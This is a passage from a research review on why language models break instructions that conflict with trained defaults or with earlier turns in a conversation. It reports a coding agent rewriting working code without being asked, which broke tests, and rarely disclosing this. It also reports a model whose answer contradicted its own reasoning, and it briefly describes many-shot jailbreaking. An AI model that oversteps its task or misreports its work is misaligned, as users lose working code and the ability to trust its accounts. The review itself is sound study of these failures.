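Rana then looked for where in the network the failures and successes separate, using the logit lens, which converts the internal state after each layer into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. With or without a ban, the banned word's probability was close to zero for most of the model's 28 layers and rose only in the last six. On prompts with P₀ of at least 0.8, its final probability without the ban was 0.94 where the ban would fail and 0.93 where it would work. With the ban, it was 0.86 where the ban failed and 0.22 where it worked.

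Each layer has an attention step followed by a feed-forward network, which processes the vector at each position separately. On these same prompts, the last layer's feed-forward network added 12.4 to the banned word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes. Attention in that layer subtracted 0.8 in failures and 1.2 in successes. So in failures, the feed-forward network added 2.7 more to the banned word's score than in successes, and attention subtracted 0.4 less.

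To check that these late layers matter causally, Rana took the internal state from the run without the ban and copied it, one layer at a time, into the run with the ban. Copying it at any of the first 18 layers changed almost nothing. Where the ban had worked, copying it at the last layer raised the word's probability by 0.38 on average, so the late states must have carried the ban's effect. Where the ban had failed, copying lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, which suggests that the ban had made the word more likely. This average probably exaggerates how typical that is, because Rana selected prompts evenly across the range of P₀, while most failures occur at high P₀ and the ban usually raises a word's probability only when P₀ is low. The ban raised the word's probability in 27% of all 624 failures, compared with 13% of successes.

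The model attended more to the banned word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes. This pattern of attention therefore cannot be what makes a ban fail. The first version of the study had suggested that mentioning "Paris" causes failures by drawing the model's attention to Paris, without checking how common the pattern was in successes. Rana recommends that operators avoid naming the forbidden word, for instance by banning all cities instead of Paris, but has not tested whether this helps.

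Some of these violations may come from training to answer correctly rather than from simple disobedience. A model that must complete "The capital of France is" with one word has no good alternative to "Paris", so it has to break the ban on that word or give a bad answer. The closer P₀ is to 1, the fewer acceptable alternatives there tend to be. Rana also measured P₀ after post-training, so some of these default answers may come from that stage, as do the habits that the Inverse IFEval benchmark targets.

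Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, avoided the first problem by making sure that obeying always led to a correct answer. One prompt defined "doctor" as "forest" and then asked for a word related to "doctor". The definition pointed to "forest" and the ordinary meaning to "hospital". For comparison, other prompts gave the same definition to a word with weak associations, such as "class". With natural logarithms, the measure of interference was

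interference = [ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)] for "class" − [ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)] for "doctor"

In a Gemma model with 2 billion parameters, the first bracket averaged 16.6 over six neutral words and the second was 8.0, so the interference was 8.6. But 8.0 still means the model gave "forest" about 3,000 times the probability of "hospital", so a count of wrong answers would have missed the effect of the old meaning.

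Average interference was positive in all 11 models, which had between 1 and 9 billion parameters, and it was smaller in larger models and in instruction-tuned ones. Interference also grew with the strength of the familiar association, as the probability view predicts, except when the definition replaced a word with its opposite. After Wang controlled for other factors, each extra unit of preference for the familiar word added only about 0.11 units of interference, compared with about 1 if the old association had carried over in full.

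Bans do not seem unusually hard to follow in themselves. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, gave models formatting instructions along with a demanding task, and found that instructions to avoid something held up comparatively well, while compliance with instructions about how to end a response fell by up to 50%. *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (2026) gave 15 models rules that were impossible to satisfy all at once. The models generally kept a prohibition and gave up a requirement, although they favored an instruction to include something concrete over one to avoid something more abstract. When they broke a ban on a letter, they usually did so near the start of the response, which suggests they had not gradually lost track of the rule.

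### Reversed tasks and the size of the model

Farajidizaji and Raina's experiments show how the strength of a learned default changes with a model's size. The table gives the models' failure rates on six of the nine datasets. As before, the failure rate is the percentage of correctly answered questions on which a model repeats its answer when asked for a wrong option, the opposite sentiment or twice the answer.

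| Parameters | Reading | Science | Film reviews | Financial news | Arithmetic (MAWPS) | Arithmetic (MultiArith) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 95.7 | 79.8 | 93.6 | 97.7 | 60.8 | 60.7 |
| 2 billion | 98.0 | 92.1 | 84.1 | 94.1 | 24.2 | 21.5 |
| 4 billion | 80.7 | 36.1 | 36.8 | 32.5 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| 9 billion | 25.1 | 20.1 | 49.9 | 57.3 | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 27 billion | 4.2 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 2.4 | 5.6 | 17.7 |

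The smallest model correctly identified the sentiment of 93% of the financial sentences, but when asked for the opposite label, it almost always gave the same one as before. Farajidizaji and Raina conclude that doing a task and following an instruction about it are distinct abilities. That supports the view that developers have to train models separately to follow instructions. However, the researchers chose these five models because they share an architecture and a post-training recipe, so a difference in training examples is unlikely to explain why the largest model follows the instruction and the smallest does not. Post-training may teach compliance, but a model apparently needs a certain size to learn it well. Wei and colleagues found something similar in 2021, when instruction tuning improved large models' performance on unseen tasks but worsened that of small models.

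Supporters of the probability view can also explain the trend by arguing that a larger model is better at working out which output fits the instruction, so the default has less influence. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because a model's ability to interpret instructions and its general ability both improve with size.

The improvement was also less steady than the first and last rows suggest. On both sentiment datasets in the table, the 9-billion-parameter model did worse than the one with 4 billion. Its failure rate on financial news averaged 57% but varied widely between the three wordings of the instruction. Given the average and the standard deviation, the rate must have been below 7% for one wording and above 80% for another. An operator who tried only one of these two wordings could have concluded that the model always obeys, or that it almost never does.

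On MultiArith, a set of 180 word problems, the failure rate rose from 5.2% for the 9-billion-parameter model to 17.7% for the largest. Farajidizaji and Raina suggest that the largest model sometimes returned to the familiar goal of solving the problem. McKenzie and colleagues had already found tasks on which larger models do worse because a memorized pattern conflicts with the instruction, which they called inverse scaling. But the two rates cover different sets of problems, because each counts only those the model solved under the ordinary instruction. The largest model solved 97% and the smaller one 78%, so the largest model's rate includes about 34 more problems, which were presumably harder. It returned the undoubled answer only about 24 more times, so failures on the additional problems could account for the whole increase. Farajidizaji and Raina do not report whether they did.

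All the models ran with their reasoning mode off and were allowed to give only the final answer, so they had to find the right answer and transform it without writing out any intermediate steps.

### Programs with altered rules

A model may fail to double a number because it is bad at arithmetic, so it is useful to separate errors caused by conflict with a default from errors caused by ordinary difficulty. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did this with computer programs in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*. They gave models a program in a simplified version of C, along with formal rules for what every symbol does, and asked for the final value of each variable. Such rules are realistic, since Python and C++ let programmers give "+" a new meaning.

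The programs came in three versions. The first used the ordinary rules. The second swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" subtracted, "−" added and "<" meant "greater than". The third replaced each symbol with a character from the Caucasian Albanian script, which models have rarely seen, and the rules gave that character the symbol's ordinary meaning. The line x = 7 + 2 sets x to 9 under the ordinary rules, to 5 with swapped symbols, and to 9 again when an unfamiliar character replaces the plus sign.

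A model has to look up meanings in both altered versions, but only the swapped symbols have an old meaning that conflicts with the new one. If looking up meanings were the main difficulty, the unfamiliar characters should be at least as hard, especially since they make the programs longer in tokens. The table shows the percentage of 162 short, human-written programs for which each model found the right final values. The first three result columns use rules written as small individual steps, and the last uses a coarser notation called K.

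| Model | Ordinary symbols | Swapped symbols | Unfamiliar symbols | Swapped symbols, K notation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 98 | 100 | 97 |
| GPT-5-mini | 100 | 79 | 99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 63 | 95 | 41 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 7 | 86 | 71 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 32B | 95 | 3 | 77 | 21 |
| DeepSeek's Llama 70B | 89 | 2 | 59 | 2 |
| DeepSeek's Qwen 14B | 58 | 2 | 29 | 2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, step by step | 77 | 2 | 48 | 3 |
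| Qwen2.5 32B, step by step | 69 | 3 | 33 | 8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, step by step | 68 | 4 | 41 | 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 65 | 3 | 27 | 2 |

Ten of the 11 models did much worse with swapped symbols than with unfamiliar ones. o3-mini lost 5 percentage points with unfamiliar symbols and 37 with swapped ones. This is probably the best evidence in this area that a learned default interferes with a rule, because unfamiliar symbols cause much less trouble. Thimmaiah and colleagues summarize the losses from altered rules and more complex programs as up to 40 to 60 points, but some individual models lost over 90.

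The researchers first checked that the models could read the notation by having them match a formal rule with its description in English. Most models were nearly always right, and the weakest still scored about 80% to 90%. Swapping the symbols also lowered accuracy less in a separate task, where the models only had to list the rules that apply as a program runs. With the rules in small steps, the swap reduced QwQ's accuracy at listing rules only from 49% to 44%, but reduced its accuracy on final values from 98% to 7%. *Absurd World* (2026) cites earlier benchmarks in which models stated a rule correctly and then broke it.

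The last four models in the table were not trained to reason before answering. They solved 24% to 33% of the ordinary programs when they answered directly, and between 65% and 77% when prompted to work step by step. The same prompt did not help when the symbols were swapped. The models presumably wrote out more steps but used the usual meaning of "+" in each one.

QwQ's results are the hardest to explain by probability alone. It solved 7% of the swapped programs when the rules were written in small steps and 71% when they were written in K notation, although "+" is just as strongly associated with addition in both cases. The way an operator writes a rule can evidently matter as much as the rule's strangeness.

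Gemini 2.5 Pro did almost equally well in all three versions. This is good evidence that models trained on text can learn to apply rules as such, since nearly every "+" in that text meant addition. It is unclear from the table why Gemini could do this and others could not. The models differ in size and training, and most of the companies behind them have not published the details. Rewarding a model for solving ordinary programming problems could even strengthen the default, since those problems use the standard symbols.

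Gemini's advantage shrank on harder programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues also used a program generator to produce deeply nested code with a median length of 794 lines, compared with 19 for the human-written programs. With the rules in small steps, Gemini solved 69% of these programs with ordinary symbols, 39% with swapped symbols and 47% with unfamiliar ones. Unfamiliar symbols involve no conflict, so 22 points of the 30-point drop occur without one. The conflict mattered more in K notation, where Gemini solved 26% with swapped symbols and 49% with unfamiliar ones. When the models had to write out every step of even the short programs, none got more than 35% completely right, but Gemini did no worse with swapped symbols than with ordinary ones. A model can therefore break rules because a task is long, even when the rules don't conflict with what it learned.

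### Evidence from newer models

None of these experiments included the leading models of late 2026, and the available tests of more recent models are small. In *When Models Ignore Definitions*, Thota, Rafatirad and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5, ChatGPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro 30 questions about logic and circuits. Some questions redefined a standard symbol or component. Claude and ChatGPT answered 85.7% of those questions correctly and Gemini 71.4%, a difference of one answer. One question defined AB, which normally means "A and B", as A + B ("A or B"). ChatGPT and Gemini simplified the expression that followed as if the definition were not there.

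Claude made a different kind of mistake on another question, which redefined a NAND gate, a standard circuit component, to do the opposite of what it normally does. Claude rejected the definition and used the standard one. Thota and colleagues count this as a failure, and by the terms of the question it was. But an engineer who found that definition in a manual might reasonably assume it was a misprint. A model has to determine whether an odd rule is intended, and a rule that contradicts its training data is more likely than usual to be an error.

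*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), published in November, tested a related conflict on Claude Opus 5.5. AI agents investigated simulated copies of real laboratories, and in 11 cases the researchers altered the simulation so that the cause of the result differed from the one in the published study. Opus's conclusion matched the altered laboratory in 8 of the 10 cases they could judge. This is encouraging, but the conflict was with evidence the model had gathered, not with an instruction. Opus may also have had little to override, because it may not have remembered the published conclusions. Another model, Claude Fable 5.2, recognized the source of 16 of the benchmark's tasks but remembered the published conclusion of only one.

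### People make similar mistakes

People also slip when a habit conflicts with a rule, so these failures do not necessarily set language models apart from humans. The closest human counterpart to Rana's experiment is the Hayling test, described in *Hayling and stroop tests tap dissociable deficits and network-level neural correlates*. People hear sentences missing their last word, such as "The captain stayed with the sinking", and have to finish them with a completely unrelated word, such as "table". Healthy people often manage this by naming objects they can see in the room.

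People usually need extra time. *Executive function abilities in cognitively healthy young and older adults* (Idowu and Szameitat, 2023) found that people aged 18 to 33 took 6.8 seconds longer over this part of the test than over the part in which they gave the obvious endings. People aged 60 to 84 took 28.3 seconds longer. The Qwen model in Rana's experiment had no such extra time, because its first word was its answer.

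The Hayling test also differs from Rana's in that almost any unrelated word is acceptable. *Challenging large language models' "intelligence" with human tools* (Loconte, Orrù and colleagues, 2024) included an Italian version in a set of neuropsychological tests, and GPT-4 scored in the normal human range on everything except planning. This is some reason to suspect that the lack of a good alternative contributed to the violations Rana counted, although GPT-4 was also much stronger than the model Rana used.

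The best-known human example is the Stroop task, in which people see a colour word such as "red" printed in blue and have to name the colour of the ink. Reading is so automatic that the word interferes. In *CogBattery*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 54 open models a text version, with a written label in place of the ink, and compared their results with published results for 521 people. When the word and the colour conflicted, people's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 92.5%, while the models' average fell from 92.6% to 55.5%. The models answered with the word itself 37.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for people.

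Most of these models were small. Among the nine with at least 27 billion parameters, the difference from people was much smaller, and Hou and colleagues could not rule out that there was no difference. They did not test closed models or give people the text version, so part of the difference may come from the format. On another task, which required a response to one colour but not another, people responded when they should not have 21.4% of the time, and the nine larger models never did. However, people were under time pressure and had to resist an urge to press a button, which the models did not.

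Models that process images show a similar effect with real coloured words. *Feature Competition and Its Representational Origins in Vision Language Models* (2026) found that scale and instruction tuning reduced the interference without eliminating it. Some of the errors may be misunderstandings, because the study's main question, "What color is the word in this image?", could reasonably be taken to be about the word's meaning.

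In reasoning tasks, beliefs about the world can get in the way of judging whether an argument is valid. If all students read, and some people who read are professors, it does not follow that some students are professors. People are good at noticing this kind of error when the conclusion sounds odd. When the conclusion is believable, they often accept an equally bad argument, and in one earlier study they did so about 90% of the time. Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks*, gave the same problems to people and to several language models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Both tended to call an argument valid when its conclusion was believable. Even after the researchers allowed for the type of problem, people and models tended to do badly on the same individual items.

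On a much easier task, which asked what follows if puddles are bigger than seas, both people and models were usually right, and their beliefs made little difference to accuracy. McCoy and colleagues would expect this of a language model, because in their account the prior changes the answer only when the model is unsure how to do the task. But people show the same pattern without having been trained on next-token prediction. Models may have picked up the bias from human writing, or it may arise in any system that learns from experience what tends to be true. Lampinen and colleagues raise the second possibility, but their experiments don't distinguish between the two.

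They also used the Wason selection task, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to check a rule. If the rule is that every card with a D on one side has a 3 on the other, they should turn over the D and the 7, but many choose the D and the 3. People do far better when the rule is that anyone drinking alcohol must be at least 21, although the logic is identical. In earlier research, even mathematics students and professional mathematicians solved the abstract version less than half the time. Because these people know the logical rule, failing to apply a rule in an unfamiliar setting is weak evidence that a person or a model has never learned it.

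## When an instruction contradicts the pattern of the conversation

In the tests with banned words and swapped symbols, the competing pattern came from training, but a conversation can also create one. If a user asks for every answer in Russian and the first ten are in French, the instruction conflicts with ten examples when the model writes the eleventh. This kind of regularity in the input is a context pattern. Researchers can strengthen it by adding examples, which makes it easier to study than a default learned from trillions of tokens.

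### How a transformer continues a pattern

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes attention heads that copy patterns from earlier in the input. These induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of the token that followed it.

When a model processes the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", a head in one layer copies into each token's vector a record of the token just before it, so the vector for "sat" records that "cat" came before. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "cat" gives a large attention weight to "sat", because its vector records "cat" as the preceding token, and raises the score of "sat" as the next token. Once the model has written "sat", the same process raises the score of "on", and so on through the sentence.

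The procedure also works on random tokens that never occurred together in training, so it differs from a table of n-gram counts. It is a small general rule that models learn from next-token prediction, and it helps with prediction because real text repeats itself so much. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) used training text in which 31.7% of tokens completed a pair of tokens that had appeared earlier in the same passage. Induction heads are therefore good evidence that prediction teaches rules, although in this case the learned rule can work against the rule an operator has written.

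Olsson and colleagues found that induction heads form during a short period early in training, when models also get much better at using earlier text to predict later text. They proposed that these heads, including a looser kind that matches similar as well as identical tokens, account for most in-context learning. Their evidence was causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones.

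Later work has weakened this proposal. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) disabled different heads in 12 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Learning from examples depended mainly on function-vector heads, which encode the task. In the prompt "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", for example, the task is to name a country's capital, and the model cannot copy the answer, "Cairo", from the prompt. In models with over a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while leaving function-vector heads intact did about as little harm as disabling random heads. But many function-vector heads started out as induction heads earlier in training.

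Şahin and colleagues went further and trained a billion-parameter model without rewarding it for predicting the 31.7% of tokens that a model could predict by copying. It was 66% less accurate than an ordinary model at repeating random sequences. But on 34 tasks like the one with capitals, when the right answer did not appear among the examples, it scored 22.1% and the ordinary model scored 15.1%. A model can thus continue a pattern by copying tokens or by recognizing the task, and recognizing the task does not seem to depend much on copying.

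### How many examples it takes

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat examples as evidence that accumulates against a model's starting tendency. They gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of an assistant answering yes-or-no questions the way a psychopath or a narcissist might. Post-training discourages such answers. With the first few examples their probability hardly changed, then it rose steeply and levelled off. The researchers described the curve with

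log odds of continuing the pattern = b + γ × N^(1−α)

where N is the number of examples and b is the starting value, which is negative when the model is unlikely to show the behaviour unprompted. The number γ (gamma) sets how much the examples count, and α (alpha), between 0 and 1, makes each new example count for less than the one before. For settings that the researchers had left out of the fitting, the predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

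Suppose, with invented values, that b is −6, γ is 1.5 and α is 0.5. The probability of continuing the pattern is 1% after one example, 18% after nine, 50% after 16 and 82% after 25. If b is −12 instead, the tipping point moves from 16 examples to 64. After 50 examples, a model with b at −6 continues the pattern 99% of the time, and one with b at −12 only 20%. Doubling a model's resistance, as measured by b, can therefore greatly change its score on a test with 50 examples. Bigelow and colleagues did not test a written instruction that contradicted the examples, but such an instruction would presumably lower b.

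### Scripted answers that break the instruction

Camassa and Shiller (2026) tested this conflict in *Do as I Say, Not as I Do*. Each conversation opened with a user's instruction, such as to answer "USA" to every question, and a factual question. They then scripted between one and 50 turns in which the assistant answered "EU" instead. After one more question, the model wrote its own answer, and they scored whether it matched the instruction or the scripted turns. They ran 420 conversations per instruction on each model, 35 at each of twelve lengths.

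Of the 16 instructions, five required a fixed phrase. Eight required a way of answering that produces different text each time, such as translating every question into Russian when the scripted turns contained French translations, or writing code in JavaScript when the scripted turns contained Python. The other three were added in a follow-up with only three models.

Camassa and Shiller have since revised the paper. In the first version, from May 2026, these were the average compliance rates, with models' reasoning modes off:

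| Model | Fixed phrase (%) | Varied answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 99 | 70 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 49 | 67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 62 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 26 | 32 |
| Kimi K2 | 13 | 54 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 11 | 22 |
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 57 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 8 | 38 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4 | 42 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 | 19 |
| Hermes-4 70B | 2 | 4 |
| Qwen3 235B | 1 | 32 |

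The averages cover all twelve lengths, half of which had eight or fewer scripted turns. A model that always obeyed the instruction after one or two scripted turns and never after three or more would score 17%. Most models near the bottom of the table must therefore have switched to the pattern almost immediately. With a fixed phrase, obedience first dropped to 50% or lower at 16 scripted turns for Claude Opus 4.6 and at eight for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Llama 3.3 still obeyed 95% of the time after 50 scripted turns.

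General ability does not explain the ranking. Qwen3 235B did worse than a much smaller model from the same family. With a fixed phrase, compliance did not correlate significantly with scores on IFBench or on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. With varied answers, the correlation with IFBench was 0.55, just short of statistical significance. Thirteen models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship, but an operator can't assume that a model with good test scores will keep following an instruction after a few contrary answers.

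Post-training explains at least some of the differences. Camassa and Shiller compared three versions of OLMo 3.1 32B from successive stages of post-training. After supervised fine-tuning alone, the model obeyed 43% of the time with one scripted turn and a fixed phrase as the output. Preference tuning raised this to 85%, and it raised compliance for varied answers from 30% to 94%. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then added nothing, although it had outperformed preference tuning in Pyatkin and colleagues' experiments. Perhaps rewarding single answers gives a model little practice at following an instruction that earlier answers have broken. Even the final version of OLMo stopped obeying entirely by 16 scripted turns when the output was a fixed phrase.

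The reason the two Llama models did so well is unknown. Camassa and Shiller mention the chat format, the training data and Meta's emphasis on obeying system prompts as possible explanations.

### Repeated phrases and varied answers

Eleven of the 13 models obeyed more often when the required answers varied. Unlike repeating a fixed phrase, translating requires the model to use the question and to write different text every time. The follow-up tested these differences separately. In one test, models had to label each question "science" or "humanities" after scripted turns that always answered "economics". They had to read the question but write only one word. In two others, models had to ignore the question and write a few sentences, either about a random animal after scripted turns about geography, or about a random geographical topic after scripted turns about animals.

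| Required output | Gemma-3 27B (%) | GPT-5.2 (%) | Llama 3.3 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "USA" every time | 8 | 10 | 99 |
| A one-word label for the question | 20 | 17 | 93 |
| Sentences about an animal | 40 | 94 | 73 |
| Sentences about geography | 42 | 79 | 51 |

For Gemma and GPT-5.2, varied text helped a great deal and reading the question helped only a little. Camassa and Shiller conclude that variety is the main factor. But Llama followed the instruction less often when its answers had to vary. They call Llama a partial exception because it was close to the maximum in both kinds of follow-up test, but its scores of 51% and 73% don't seem close to the maximum. The conclusion therefore rests on two models, plus the less controlled comparison in the larger table.

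The chat format may explain why a repeated phrase is so hard to override. In the scripted conversations, "EU" follows every marker that opens an assistant turn. When the model reaches a new marker, an induction head can find up to 50 earlier markers with the same continuation. Copying is less useful when the pattern is translating into French, because French sentences begin in many ways. To continue that pattern, a model has to represent the translation task. Camassa and Shiller propose a similar explanation, but they did not look inside the models to check it.

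If this is right, tests with fixed phrases underestimate how well models follow instructions in ordinary conversations, where answers vary. The tests would still be informative for systems that repeatedly return one of a few labels, such as those that sort customer complaints.

### Trained values and written reasoning

Models also complied more often when the instruction agreed with what they had learned to say. On average across models, they obeyed 32% of the time when the instruction was to say "I love being helpful" and the scripted turns said "I hate being helpful", and 18% of the time when the two were reversed. They obeyed 33% of the time when the instruction was to say "The earth is round" and the scripted turns said "The earth is flat", and 23% of the time when these were reversed.

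Claude Opus 4.6 accounts for about half of the average gap. It complied 87% of the time when the instruction called for the friendly or true phrase and 6% when it called for the opposite. Reversing the instruction also reversed the scripted turns, so in the second case the earlier turns used the friendly or true phrase. Opus gave that phrase around nine times out of ten, whether it came from the instruction or from the examples. Much of the 87% may therefore be a learned default that happens to match the instruction. When Opus had to work its liking or dislike of being helpful into a longer answer, the gap was only one percentage point.

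Writing out reasoning before answering helped considerably in the two models the researchers tried it on. Hermes-4 70B went from 2% to 68% with fixed phrases and from 4% to 60% with varied answers. GPT-5.2 reached 64% with fixed phrases and 92% with varied answers. Its fixed-phrase score without reasoning is 10% in one of the paper's tables and 17% in another, but the improvement is large either way. The answer did not always match the reasoning. In one case, Hermes wrote that the earlier "EU" answers were mistakes and that the response should be "USA", then answered "EU".

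Models do not reliably predict whether they will follow an instruction that contradicts the pattern. Before the final question in the fixed-phrase tests, Camassa and Shiller asked the models to predict whether they would follow the instruction or the pattern. The predictions were right 83.5% of the time, but always predicting the pattern would have been right 73% of the time. Llama 3.3 predicted that it would obey in 14% of cases and obeyed in 93%. Asking for a prediction also changed how some models behaved. Compliance rose from 10% to 33% for GPT-5.2 and fell from 41% to 14% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

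### Coding agents and outdated instruction files

The opposite problem occurs with coding agents. Developers often keep a file of instructions for these agents in a project, and the agent software adds it to the model's input at the start of every session. The file may not be updated as the code changes. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites an analysis of 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of AI configuration files had never changed since developers added them.

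Xu and Wu built 40 small Python projects in which the instruction file specified one convention and all the existing code used another. For example, the file might specify print commands for status messages while every module used Python's logging system. They tested each pair of conventions in both directions, so a model's general preference for logging, for example, could not determine the result. Claude Code (running Claude Sonnet 5.5) and OpenAI's Codex CLI (running GPT-6 Sol) added a feature to each project. The request described the feature but did not mention conventions.

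Across 160 runs with no further guidance, 90.1% of the agents' choices matched the file and 4.2% matched the code. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of its 80 runs but still mostly followed the file. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to match the file in 20 of its 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those.

In another 160 runs, the researchers added one sentence to the user's instruction file, telling agents to "follow the conventions used in the existing code" when code and documentation disagree, and to report each inconsistency. The share of choices that matched the code rose from 4.2% to 91.4%. No agent rewrote existing code, and all the tests passed.

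Xu and Wu attribute the original behaviour to how developers train models to rank their sources. Models learn to give tool output less authority than instructions, so that a command hidden on a web page cannot redirect them. Here, the model received the instruction file as an instruction and the code as output from a file-reading tool. This explanation is plausible, but the added sentence is a weak test of it, because a model that follows instructions would follow a new one about which source to prefer, whatever the reason it had preferred the file. A more direct test would be to deliver the same instruction file as tool output, or place the code in the user's message, and see whether the agents' choices changed.

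The experiment rules out emphatic wording as the only reason the agents preferred the file. Claude Code introduces the file with an emphatic statement that its instructions "OVERRIDE any default behavior". Codex CLI adds no such statement, yet 93.9% of its choices matched the file, compared with 86.4% for Claude Code. But Claude Code followed the file in fewer than half of its choices about configuration and about how to store amounts of money.

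Camassa and Shiller's models often abandoned an explicit instruction after a handful of contrary answers, while Xu and Wu's agents kept following one despite a whole project of contrary code. The experiments differ in too many ways to say exactly why. The coding agents used newer models, their output was varied, and the pattern came from files instead of the assistant's own turns. But each experiment also included a comparison that kept the pattern the same. The OLMo versions read the same scripted turns and differed only in their training, and the coding agents read the same projects with and without one extra sentence. Both changes had large effects, so the strength of a context pattern alone does not determine whether a model follows an instruction.

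*Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (2026) extends training on ranked instructions to conflicts between whole tasks. It reports that models learn to treat the higher-priority instruction as a function and the lower-priority one as its input data. If an operator asks for a translation and the text contains a question, the model should translate the question instead of answering it. Scripted assistant turns are harder to rank because they are neither instructions nor external data.

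### When earlier turns are evidence of what the user wants

Continuing a pattern is sometimes reasonable. A person who asks for Russian, receives French 43 times and keeps asking questions without complaint may well be happy with French. In one of Camassa and Shiller's conversations, Hermes-4 inferred that the user had probably meant French and that the original instruction was an error. Inferring a request from examples is also useful. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested this ability by giving models pairs of inputs and outputs and having them write the instruction that connects them. Many users prefer to show a model what they want with a few examples, and a model that ignored patterns would be worse at helping them.

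The scripted turns are weak evidence of the user's wishes, though, because the user did not write them and only failed to object. It is also hard to see why someone who asked for "USA" would come to want "EU" as the answer to a chemistry question. A model's own earlier replies can mislead it even when nobody wants it to continue them. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models often solve a problem when they get all the information at once but fail when the same information arrives over several turns. The paper attributes much of this to what it calls self-anchored drift.

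One of Camassa and Shiller's smaller tests helps to separate reasonable inference about the user's wishes from mere continuation of the pattern. They told six models in advance that some of the assistant's answers would be scripted, and that the models should follow the instruction once the scripting stopped. The models then had no reason to treat the earlier answers as a sign of what the user wanted. When the required answer was "USA", compliance rose from 14% to 54% for Gemma-3 12B, from 8% to 35% for Gemma-3 27B and from 73% to 90% for GPT-5.2 with reasoning. It rose by less than ten percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reached only 46% and 11%.

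A good deal of pattern-following remained even after the explanation removed the best reason for it. The improvement is also hard to interpret because the explanation repeated the instruction, and a reminder alone might have helped. Llama 3.3 got worse, dropping from 100% to 52%. Camassa and Shiller attribute this to noise in a small sample, but a drop that large is unlikely to be chance, even with only 15 conversations at each length.

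Similar doubts apply to the coding agents. Xu and Wu call the instruction file outdated because they designed the projects that way, but the agents apparently had no history to show whether the file or the code was older. A team that had just decided to switch from logging to print would have the same file and the same code, and would want new code to follow the file. A careful employee would ask which to follow, but the agents were working unattended. The closest they could come to asking was to follow one source and report the conflict, as Claude Code nearly always did. Rewriting working modules without being asked is much harder to defend, particularly since Codex CLI mentioned the conflict in only two of its 80 final replies.

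Sometimes a model should follow its instructions even when the examples show exactly what the user wants. In an attack called many-shot jailbreaking, a user fills the prompt with invented exchanges, sometimes hundreds of them, in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, and then adds a real request. The exchanges do show that the user wants a harmful answer, but the operator's rule against giving one still applies.

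## Which failures come from text and which from later training

Camassa and Shiller compared 13 models that all began as text predictors, and compliance ranged from 1% to 99% when the models were told to repeat a fixed phrase. Ordinary text is unlikely to explain such a wide range. After pretraining, developers also train models on example answers and with rewards, and either kind of training can give a model habits that conflict with an instruction. It matters which stage is responsible because developers can rewrite thousands of example answers much more easily than trillions of tokens of text.

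A habit learned in pretraining should already exist in the base model. One caused by example answers should appear or grow stronger after supervised fine-tuning, and one caused by rewards should do so after reinforcement learning. Most evidence is less direct than a comparison between these stages, because researchers usually test only the finished model.

### Labels on multiple-choice answers

Lim and Lim (2025), in *The Atomic Instruction Gap*, tested 20 instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters on exam questions from MMLU, which has four options per question. They gave the models a very simple instruction, "Respond with only the letter." They then relabelled the options with the numbers 1 to 4 or the Roman numerals I to IV, and changed the instruction to match. Average accuracy was 63% with numbers, 42% with letters and 33% with Roman numerals. One Llama model with 70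 billion parameters scored 81% with numbers and 8% with Roman numerals.

Changing the labels did not change the facts the models had learned, but the models often failed to answer with a permitted label. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test with up to ten options, 99% of answers were permitted labels when these were numbers, compared with 51% for letters and 44% for Roman numerals. Many models wrote a number regardless of the instruction. The scoring was also strict. "B. Kidney" would count as wrong where the answer was "B", so some of the failures may be correct answers with extra text. The instruction had some effect, since leaving it out lowered accuracy with Roman numerals by another 11 percentage points on average.

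The preference for numbers is odd if models simply reproduce what is common, because exams and quizzes usually label their options with letters. Lim and Lim offer two explanations that do not fit together well. In one place they attribute the preference to instruction tuning, and in another they say it comes from pretraining and instruction tuning fails to remove it. Their best evidence is a comparison of five tuned models with their base versions on MMLU-Pro. The table shows accuracy for the three Qwen pairs, with the base models' figures calculated from the tuned models' scores and the reported changes.

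| Qwen model | Numbers (%) | Letters (%) | Roman numerals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion, base | 12.7 | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| 0.5 billion, tuned | 13.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1.5 billion, base | 20.6 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
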